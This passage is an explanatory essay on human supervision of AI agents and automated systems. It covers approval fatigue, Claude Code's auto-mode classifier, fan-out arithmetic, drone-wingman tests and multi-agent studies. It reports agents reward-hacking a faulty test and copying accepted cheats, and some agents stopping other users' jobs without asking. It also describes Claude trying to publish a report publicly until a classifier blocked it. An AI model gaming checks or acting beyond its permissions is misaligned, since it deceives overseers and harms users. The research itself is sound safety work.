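Approval fatigue is a related problem, in which people stop reading requests because they have already approved so many. Anthropic's test showed signs of both problems. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, before fatigue could explain much, and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Some may not have recognised the danger, and none had their own work at risk, so developers might be more careful with their own projects. Still, both rates are far below the 70 percent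 assumed earlier for an attentive shop owner.

**People lose skills they don't use.** Bainbridge reports that experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while beginners make it swing around the target. An expert who has spent a few years just monitoring the process may have become a beginner again. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, so they should be more skilled than usual.

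Two recent studies give some support, though neither involved plant operators. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found a potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before the system was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one.

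The programmers' results fit a longer-term worry of Bainbridge's. She suspected that the automated plants of the early 1980s relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. Similarly, the senior programmers who review an agent's code today learned to review code by writing it themselves.

**A better machine is harder to check.** Bainbridge saw a problem that neither alertness nor practice would solve. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that those decisions are right, which she called "an impossible task". In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier AI models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

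The evidence supports the argument fairly well, but the argument is about control, which is easy to confuse with safety. A more reliable machine can be safer even if its supervisor gets bored and catches few of its errors. If a machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 actions and its supervisor catches 70 percent of them, three get through. If a better machine makes one error in 1,000 actions and its supervisor catches only 5 percent of errors, about one gets through.

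This count gives every error equal weight. The National Academies cite research on a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results in normal operation but may worsen them when something fails. The remaining errors are likely to be unusual, and people are least prepared to limit the damage from those. This hardly matters for a product description, but with a missile or a hospital's drug orders, a single such failure could outweigh years of better average results.

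### Fewer and better interventions

If people are bad at approving every step, they could approve fewer, better-chosen steps. Anthropic found that users refuse only 3 percent of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, although they may reject a plan because they want something else rather than because it is dangerous.

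The US Defense Department has adopted a similar principle for its own programmers. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires a human to review and approve AI changes to software functions critical to security or safety. But it also requires code review for everything else AI writes, and the volume could bring back approval fatigue.

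A good time for a person to intervene is just before an action that could have serious consequences or is hard to undo, especially if the person may know something the agent doesn't. In the outage, that was just before the agent restored the old version of the payment service. Approving each search of the logs would have added nothing. But a step that looks routine is sometimes dangerous. The developer whose site went down for 33 minutes had asked only for a repaired login system, and a plan to repair it might have looked harmless.

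Another approach is to keep people involved enough to stay competent. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then for the same reason. She also thought that when people must check a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by a method and at a pace that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. She ended with the irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

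This uses up some of the time that automation saved, so managers will be tempted to skip it. It can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid had this effect because the operators still made every decision themselves and now had to check the computer as well. Writing one change a week without the agent is probably a better use of a programmer's time than rereading everything the agent produces.

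The third approach is to hand routine checking to a machine. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier examines actions before they run and tries to block any that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

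Anthropic ran the classifier on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its figures imply these results:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The classifier caught 89 percent. Having a tester also review every command would have raised the share only to 89.6 percent, because people missed nearly everything the classifier missed. A person who saw just a few doubtful cases might do much better, but the test did not measure that.

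Results from real use suggest the same. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This evidence is less certain because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on these results, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through, and asks for more independent confirmation. An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that when it was unclear how much the user had authorised, the classifier missed significantly more than Anthropic had reported.

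Bainbridge had already asked who notices when the alarm system stops working. Auto mode partly addresses this by returning to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The person therefore has to resume approving actions when the agent is behaving most strangely, perhaps after hours of not watching it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

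Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm. This makes the agents less useful, since an agent that cannot reach the payment system cannot repair it. But restricting access is the only one of these measures that still works when nobody is paying attention, and it is usually worth the lost usefulness for actions that nobody could undo.

### Supervision or teaming

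Tsamados and colleagues argue that supervisory control itself is part of the problem, because it divides the work in advance and works poorly when circumstances change. They cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which has fired on friendly aircraft. The Army's investigation found that operators commonly lost track of what was in the air and that training standards were missing.

They also describe a vicious circle in which operators who rarely intervene get worse at it, and their poor interventions then convince the organisation that it needs more automation.

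Tsamados and colleagues argue that general AI models make supervision harder. The same request can produce different behaviour on different days, so a supervisor can't easily tell what is abnormal. People also have to be involved more often than with older automation, to word requests and check answers. When a supervisor steps in only after something has gone wrong, Tsamados and colleagues call this negative control. They recommend adding positive control, in which people keep shaping the work as it proceeds.

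One proposal for keeping people in control is human-machine teaming, which has four requirements: a shared understanding of the task and of each member's limits, good communication, commitment, and shared conventions. Commitment bears most directly on control. If an agent commits to changing only the login page, its human partner can check whether it kept that commitment by looking for changes anywhere else.

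The proposal partly resolves the conundrum, because a person who does some of the work stays more aware and keeps more skill than one who only watches. It helps less when an agent works overnight while its partner sleeps, or when one person supervises several agents at once. The evidence is also thin. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 experiments, most of them short simulations or games, and acknowledge that research on teaming has focused on performance rather than control.

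Their argument about trust is weaker still. They suggest that an established team with its own conventions would be less likely to trust the machine too much, but they also report that people trust a system more the longer it has performed well, and an established partner has usually performed well for a long time.

The two approaches work better together than either would alone. During the outage, the engineer exercised positive control by changing the agent's plan, and could still refuse the final command. Teaming improves decisions like the change of plan, but people still need the power to refuse for times when the team's members have misunderstood each other.

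### The moral crumple zone

When control fails, the person nearest the machine often takes the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper, which The Straits Times quotes. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the person who made the last decision in a complex automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility for the failure of the system as a whole.

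One of Anthropic's testers who approved a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones would be in this position if it had happened at work. The records would contain a name, a time and an approval, but not the fact that about 95 out of 100 people approved such commands at that point in a session. When nearly everyone makes the same mistake, the arrangement explains it better than the individual does, and whoever designed or chose that arrangement should bear most of the responsibility.

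A moral crumple zone can look like tracing because both lead from an outcome to a person, but tracing requires that this person understood the system or was in a position to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding someone responsible who doesn't meet this condition may be unfair and hard to defend in court. The Pentagon's new software instruction makes developers fully accountable for code they produce with AI. If they don't get enough time to read that code, the instruction creates a moral crumple zone instead of keeping them in control.

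### What the rules require

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't use the term "meaningful human control" or require a person to approve each strike. Weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. People who authorise or operate such weapons must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

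According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the text within 90 days and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July and argued that people routinely confuse the different classes of weapon.

CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. An officer who approves every strike may still be choosing from a list that such software has filtered. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. The Pentagon replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.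 Both statements may be accurate, since the reply is about current practice.

The European Union's AI Act is more detailed, though it does not cover military systems. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

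Article 14 names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of. Awareness may not help much, since people tend to trust machines even after a warning. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the Act also generally forbids acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Two reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would together catch only about 25 percent of errors, or fewer if they tend to miss the same ones.

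## One person supervising several machines

Most of the supervisors described so far watched one machine. Air forces and software companies would like one person to run several, because paying someone to wait while a single agent works is expensive. How many machines one person can run depends on how long each can go without attention and how long each check takes.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, gave these two quantities names. Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can ignore a robot, on average, before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its best. The largest number of robots one person can manage, called the fan-out, is roughly

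NT/IT + 1.

The ratio is the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first one runs alone, and the 1 adds the first one back. Suppose an engineer supervises coding agents that each work acceptably for 30 minutes unattended, and each check takes 5 minutes. The engineer can check six other agents before the first needs attention again, so the fan-out is 7. If each check takes 10 minutes, the engineer can check only three others, and the fan-out falls to 4.

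This is an upper limit for identical machines that don't depend on one another. In a mixed group, each machine must be able to run unattended while the person deals with all the others. Two agents that can run for 30 minutes and one that can run for 8 are too many if every check takes 5 minutes, because the third would sometimes be left unattended for 10 minutes.

Neglect time also depends on the surroundings and on the standard the supervisor sets. A robot in a cluttered building goes wrong sooner than one in an empty hall, and a supervisor who demands better work has to come back earlier. The formula also doesn't account for the quality of the check, so it is easy to raise fan-out by supervising badly. A supervisor who approves everything after a 30-second glance has a fan-out of 61.

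### Queues and lost awareness

Seven agents would keep the engineer in the example busy every minute only if each needed help exactly when its turn came, and real agents don't take turns. If running times and checks vary at random around averages of 30 and 5 minutes, as simple queueing models assume, an agent in a group of seven waits about 8 minutes on average for each check. The engineer is still idle almost a fifth of the time, because sometimes several agents need help at once and sometimes none do. In a group of four, the average wait is under 3 minutes.

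Switching between machines lowers the fan-out further. Crandall and colleagues point out that a person returning to a robot needs a little time to catch up, and the robot's performance may keep falling in the meantime. If the engineer spends 2 minutes rereading an agent's work before each 5-minute check, the fan-out drops from 7 to 5.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added such delays to a simulation of one operator with several uncrewed aircraft. An aircraft might wait while the operator decided what to do about it, while the operator dealt with other aircraft, or because the operator had lost track of the situation. These waits cut the predicted number of aircraft one operator could handle by up to 67 percent, mainly because of lost awareness. The reduction was 36 percent even in a highly automated system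 that needed the operator only for exceptions. Reductions of that size would leave the engineer with two to four agents instead of seven, although a simulation of aircraft can only suggest the scale of the problem for software.

People also misjudge how long a machine can manage alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the time a robot can run by itself from the time its supervisor thinks it can, and reports that the two most common older formulas overestimate fan-out because they mix these times. If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes but an engineer thinks it needs a visit every 15, the engineer can run four agents instead of seven. An engineer who thinks it can work alone for an hour may take on more, but each agent will spend much of that hour doing unacceptable work.

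### Uncrewed aircraft beside a fighter pilot

The US Air Force is building a fleet of Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. The fleet depends on one person supervising several machines. The first two models are the YFQ-42A, made by General Atomics, and the YFQ-44A, made by Anduril. The service wants 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032 and 1,000 eventually, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026).

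The pilot tells an aircraft what to do, and its software works out how. The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say* reports that in 2022 an Air Force general gave "fly formation off me" as an example of a command. The general thought uncrewed aircraft could already take off, land, and plan their routes and fuel quite well. People would still decide whether to use lethal force, in line with the human judgment that Directive 3000.09 requires.

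Testing has moved quickly. The YFQ-44A first flew in October 2025, and Anduril stressed that the aircraft flew semiautonomously from the start, according to Losey (2025) in *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*. In a separate trial described by Airforce Technology, a pilot in an F-35 on the ground used a tablet to command an older drone standing in for a CCA. The drone flew for three and a half hours. In July 2026 the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an inert missile at a simulated target beyond the line of sight.

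In October 2026 an F-22 pilot commanded a single YFQ-44A drone while both aircraft were in the air. The pilot sent it broad instructions and did not fly it directly, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The drone's software turned the instructions into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or tasks (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*), so outsiders can't tell how much the software had to decide.

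Later that month, several CCAs flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. They used Hivemind, control software from Shield AI. The company did not say how many aircraft took part or which models they were.

In these tests, a pilot commanded one aircraft, and several aircraft flew together. The tests did not establish whether one fighter pilot can run several aircraft during a fight, which is where fan-out matters. At the start of December 2026, two aircraft of each model flew to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who directs operations for the unit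 preparing the aircraft for service. Bartlett said in September that the exercise would be the first live run of a CCA's whole sequence of tasks, and the first time CCAs joined older and newer fighters on an offensive mission. Bartlett expected the service to learn about trust as well as whether the radio and the "target" button worked.

Simulations are further ahead. Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, said in July 2026 that crews with CCAs were soundly beating crews without them and losing no crewed fighters. According to Military Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026), he also said that simulators with a person in the cockpit are the best way to learn to use the aircraft, because crews can run many more trials. The results are encouraging, but a simulated CCA behaves as its programmers expect, and supervision is hardest when a real one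 behaves unexpectedly.

Neglect time in the air can also change within seconds. In an invented example, a pilot needs 15 seconds to give a CCA a new instruction. If each CCA can cruise for 4 minutes without one, the formula allows 17 aircraft. If each needs a new instruction every 30 seconds once a fight begins, the formula allows three, and the pilot also has to fly a fighter. A group that the pilot can easily lead to a battle may therefore be too large to supervise during the fighting.

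The Army has met the same problem in helicopters. In October 2026 Major General Cain Baker, who commands the Army's aviation centre, complained that cockpits were filling up with tablets, data feeds and radios. According to Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*, Baker wants drones that share what they see and avoid a threat without calling the crew about every sighting. Baker said the scout helicopters that used to fly ahead of the Army's attack helicopters worked this way because their crews knew what the others needed. Fewer calls would lengthen neglect time, but the crew would also know less about what the drones were doing. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, lost awareness did more harm than queues.

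### Unexpected but correct

In a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, a test pilot who worked on the CCA flight tests argued that operators need a new skill as well as more time. Aircrews have always treated surprising behaviour as a malfunction. An ordinary uncrewed aircraft that loses contact with its pilot follows a fixed list of actions, so any departure from the list means something has broken. When an AI agent does something surprising, it may have found a good solution that nobody anticipated. The pilot compares supervising an agent to handling a dog, and warns that operators under stress will reject whatever they don't understand, which would lose the benefit that such aircraft were bought to provide.

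In one of the pilot's examples, a patrol area loses a corner. A person would follow the new boundary, but an agent might cut across to cover more ground, which may be an improvement even though it looks like an error.

The pilot wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising agents of any make. The manual would rate each task by how hard it is for the agent, since an agent trained to patrol a rectangle may adapt to a quite different mission more easily than to a patrol area of another shape. It would also state risks as probabilities and account for how much attention the operator can spare.

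The pilot's own experience also supports the case for predictability. In the software's first live flight on one of these aircraft, its task was to hold a height and speed inside a marked area, which an ordinary autopilot could do. The software turned the wrong way. The pilot, whose job was to take over from the software if necessary, commanded the aircraft to a preplanned heading, partly to reduce the risk of a collision. That pilot had only one aircraft to watch and an expert on call, and a pilot supervising four CCAs in a battle would have neither advantage.

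Some arithmetic of the kind the pilot asks for shows when each side is right. Let *p* be the chance that a surprising action is a mistake, *G* the gain if it is good and *L* the loss if it is bad. Letting it continue pays on average when

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*.

If cutting the corner of a patrol area gains about as much when it works as it loses when it fails, the operator should allow it whenever it is more likely to work than fail. If a surprising turn near another aircraft could do 100 times as much harm when it is wrong as good when it is right, the operator should allow it only if such turns are right more than 99 percent of the time, which nobody can know about software on its first flight.

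Judging a surprise on its merits also takes time. If it lengthens a check from 5 minutes to 10, the fan-out falls from 7 to 4, so operators who follow the pilot's advice may have to run fewer machines. A reasonable compromise is to demand predictability only where an error would be disastrous. If an aircraft always stays within its own band of altitude, it can turn unexpectedly without endangering anyone, and its supervisor doesn't have to work out why.

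Familiarity would make surprises easier to judge, but it takes time to build. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army on the difficulties of pairing soldiers with AI, concludes that the Army can draw on civilian experience with AI but will have to adapt it substantially. It compares human-AI teams with the best small units, where a soldier can recognise another's outline and walk in the dark, and the best staffs, who learn their commander's style and needs over time. That kind of familiarity may be hard to keep in the CCA programme. Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. A pilot who had learned how the aircraft usually turned might have to learn it again.

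### Software agents that share a job

An engineer running eight coding agents on unrelated repairs is in much the same position as the operator in Crandall and colleagues' formula. The formula applies only if no machine's performance depends on another's, so it doesn't cover agents building parts of one program. Such a program may be dangerous even if each part passes its own check.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how this happens. The researchers asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager agent split the job among eight coder agents, who could not message one another. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

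The task had two goals that no program could meet together. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between lives and money, and the researchers compared the team's choice with that of an agent working alone.

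Teams made worse choices for the patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower. The gaps were 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with two weaker models. But better models don't always widen the gap. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

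Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Teams tested the program less, noticed the harm less often, and were less likely to attempt a repair when they did notice it. The researchers then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team remained after accounting for those three behaviours.

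| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, made responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, stated what the finished program had to achieve. The lead restored the testing and repairs that a lone agent would have done, while the document seems to have made each coder more cautious about its own part. Only using both together reliably brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained the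 gap for only one model, so diffusion of responsibility is probably not the whole cause.

In the sepsis task, having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole did not close it either, and neither did requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager.

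The agents' failure to report problems matters most for a human lead. A lead who waits for agents to raise problems is in the same position as the manager in the experiment, and a coder that never runs the finished program has nothing to report. The lead would do better to state in writing what the whole product must achieve, run the finished product on realistic cases, and name one agent that may repair any part of it. This would also take less of the lead's attention, because the person could question one safety lead instead of eight coders. But no people took part in the experiment, and every model came from Anthropic.

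### Approval that spreads a mistake

An error by one agent can also change how the others behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, most running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An agent cheated if, for example, its code recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

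Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's earlier code. An automatic check marked each entry "accepted" or "rejected". A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The cause was a sentence in the team's instructions stating that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated after Vaid removed it.

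Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance only reduced copying from 96 percent to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents learn from the label that cheating is allowed and from the code how to do it, so they can still learn the method from rejected code.

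Warnings worked if they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82 percent still copied one marked as accepted in the record. In a smaller experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two.

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem. But among agents that went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record.

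Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often cheating starts in ordinary work. The rates also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

When a human lead approves one agent's work, the approval can therefore act as an instruction to all the others. If the supervisor catches a bad submission an hour later, the rest of the team may already have read it. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and making sure that warnings reach the team first. Keeping unchecked work out of the shared record would be safer still, but work would again have to wait for the supervisor's review. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat stops it from spreading.

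### One agent each, or one for everyone

The agents in those two studies had the same task. In an office, though, each person may have their own agent, and the agents may compete for the same budget or calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent that served everybody. It used five models and 77 scenarios across four settings. In each scenario, the users' requests conflicted but left room for a sensible compromise. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could communicate.

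| What the users shared | Separate agents | One agent for all | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 30% of the best possible value | 64% | A lead agent with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first, which beat the single agent in groups of 4 and 8 |
| A queue for adding code before a release | 81% of the best possible value | 92% | A lead, and the release manager's priorities for everyone: 97% |
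| A clinic's full calendar | 70.5% of urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | Stricter instructions about booking: 95.3% |
| A group food order or trip | Honoured a particular user's request about half as often as the single agent | | A block on checkout until the agent had read its messages, which rescued 73% of failed runs, against 46% for simply trying again |

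The separate agents failed in different ways. With the computing budget, many did nothing, especially in larger groups. As the number of users rose from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent to 10 percent. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the relevant request, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not reached its working context when it checked out.

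More communication did not always help. At the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 agents scored about 11 points higher without a messaging channel than with one.

A lead helped where the agents lacked a common order of priority. It made almost no difference to the group orders, where the problem was unread messages. A human lead therefore has to find out why a group is failing before adding more supervision, and can often do more by setting priorities at the start than by settling each dispute. If the agents have four researchers' jobs and one night's budget, for example, the lead might spend ten minutes ranking the jobs and then leave the agents to work until morning.

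Such a group may also have no human lead, which is a harder problem. Each researcher supervises one agent, well within anyone's fan-out, but nobody supervises the shared budget. Paliskara and colleagues note that people can't count on having a lead in shared systems that develop without planning. Someone has to be in charge of the shared resource and have the authority to prioritize one user's work over another's. An agent that answers to only one of those users is poorly placed to do this.

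## When a person and an AI do better together than either alone

Agents that shared a budget or a clinic's calendar often did worse than a single agent that served everyone. A person and an AI system can also hinder each other, and two ways to check for this are to test for augmentation and synergy. Augmentation means that the person performs better with AI than alone. Synergy, the standard Woods proposed in 1985, means that the pair performs better than either the person or the AI alone. Augmentation is much easier to achieve, since a person can do it without any teamwork by copying every answer from an AI that outperforms them.

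Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that found synergy on one task but not on another. Participants judged hotel reviews and photographs of birds with help from an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each task. The AI's help raised people's accuracy at telling fake reviews from real ones from 55 to 69 percent, which is augmentation without synergy because the AI alone was more accurate. On the birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which is synergy because together they did better than either alone.

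### What the experiments show on average

To find out which result is typical, Vaccaro and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Some of the experiments measured accuracy and others speed or quality, so they converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

*M*₁ is the average score of people working with AI, and *M*₂ is the average score of whatever they are compared with. The formula divides the difference by *s*, the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread within the groups. *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the exaggerated differences found in small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means that people working with AI scored about 5 points higher. For augmentation, *M*₂ is the score of people alone. For synergy, it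 is the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better in that experiment.

The 2024 analysis covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most used AI that predicted or classified things rather than generating text or images. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

The pair tended to beat both the person and the AI working alone when the person was better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, as with the birds. They also found losses when people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and a possible gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). Chance could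 explain the gain, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between the two kinds of task.

This made generative AI look promising, and the same three researchers have now tested it in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They had AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, and they plan to update the results as new experiments appear.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
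|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation | 0.64, from 370 effect sizes | 0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes |
| Synergy | −0.23, from 370 effect sizes | −0.35, from 171 effect sizes |

Each effect size here is one comparison, and a single experiment can produce several. On a test with a standard deviation of 10, people using generative AI would score about 5 points higher than people alone and 3.5 points lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever does better.

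The two estimates don't establish that synergy has become rarer. Their margins of error overlap a great deal, and leaving out eight unusual experiments moves the newer estimate from −0.35 to −0.20. The synergy estimate also uses only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the rest never tested the AI alone. Those 54 may not be typical, since researchers can only test an AI alone on a task it can complete alone.

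Pairs did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Augmentation was also greater when the AI explained its answers, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as ideas for future experiments. They tested many features of the studies one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, so a few could look important by chance. A feature may also occur alongside something that matters more. For instance, experiments that divide the work may have more careful designers.

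Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, and it pools gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, which an employer may value very differently. The AI agents that compiled it may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI model from another company made the same decision on 90 percent of abstracts and 83 percent of full papers.

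Peer review is slow, so even an analysis from October 2026 mostly describes people working with older models. The 2024 analysis found losses where the AI alone beat the person alone, and more pairs will be in that position if newer models beat people at more tasks.

### The condition for synergy

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out exactly when a person and an AI do better together than either alone. In their model, each answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and someone then gives the final answer. We assume for now that when the two agree, their answer is final.

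The pair can then differ from the AI only when the two disagree and the final answer follows the person. If the AI was wrong, the person has rescued the case. If the AI was right, the person has spoiled it. So

cases the pair gets right = cases the AI gets right + rescues − spoiled cases,

and the pair beats the AI only if there are more rescues than spoiled cases. The same reasoning works from the person's side. The pair beats the person only if the AI's advice corrects more of the person's errors than it introduces. Synergy requires both conditions.

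Suppose there are 1,000 cases, the AI is right in 90 percent of them and the person in 80 percent, and their errors are independent.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 720 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 180 | 20 |

The person could rescue at most 80 cases but could spoil 180. For the pair to beat the AI, the share of the 80 that the person rescues must be more than 2.25 times (180 ÷ 80) the share of the 180 that they spoil. Someone who rescues 60 percent and spoils 20 percent adds 48 right answers and loses 36, so the pair gets 912 right, 12 more than the AI alone. If that person spoils 40 percent instead, they lose 72, and the pair gets only 876 right.

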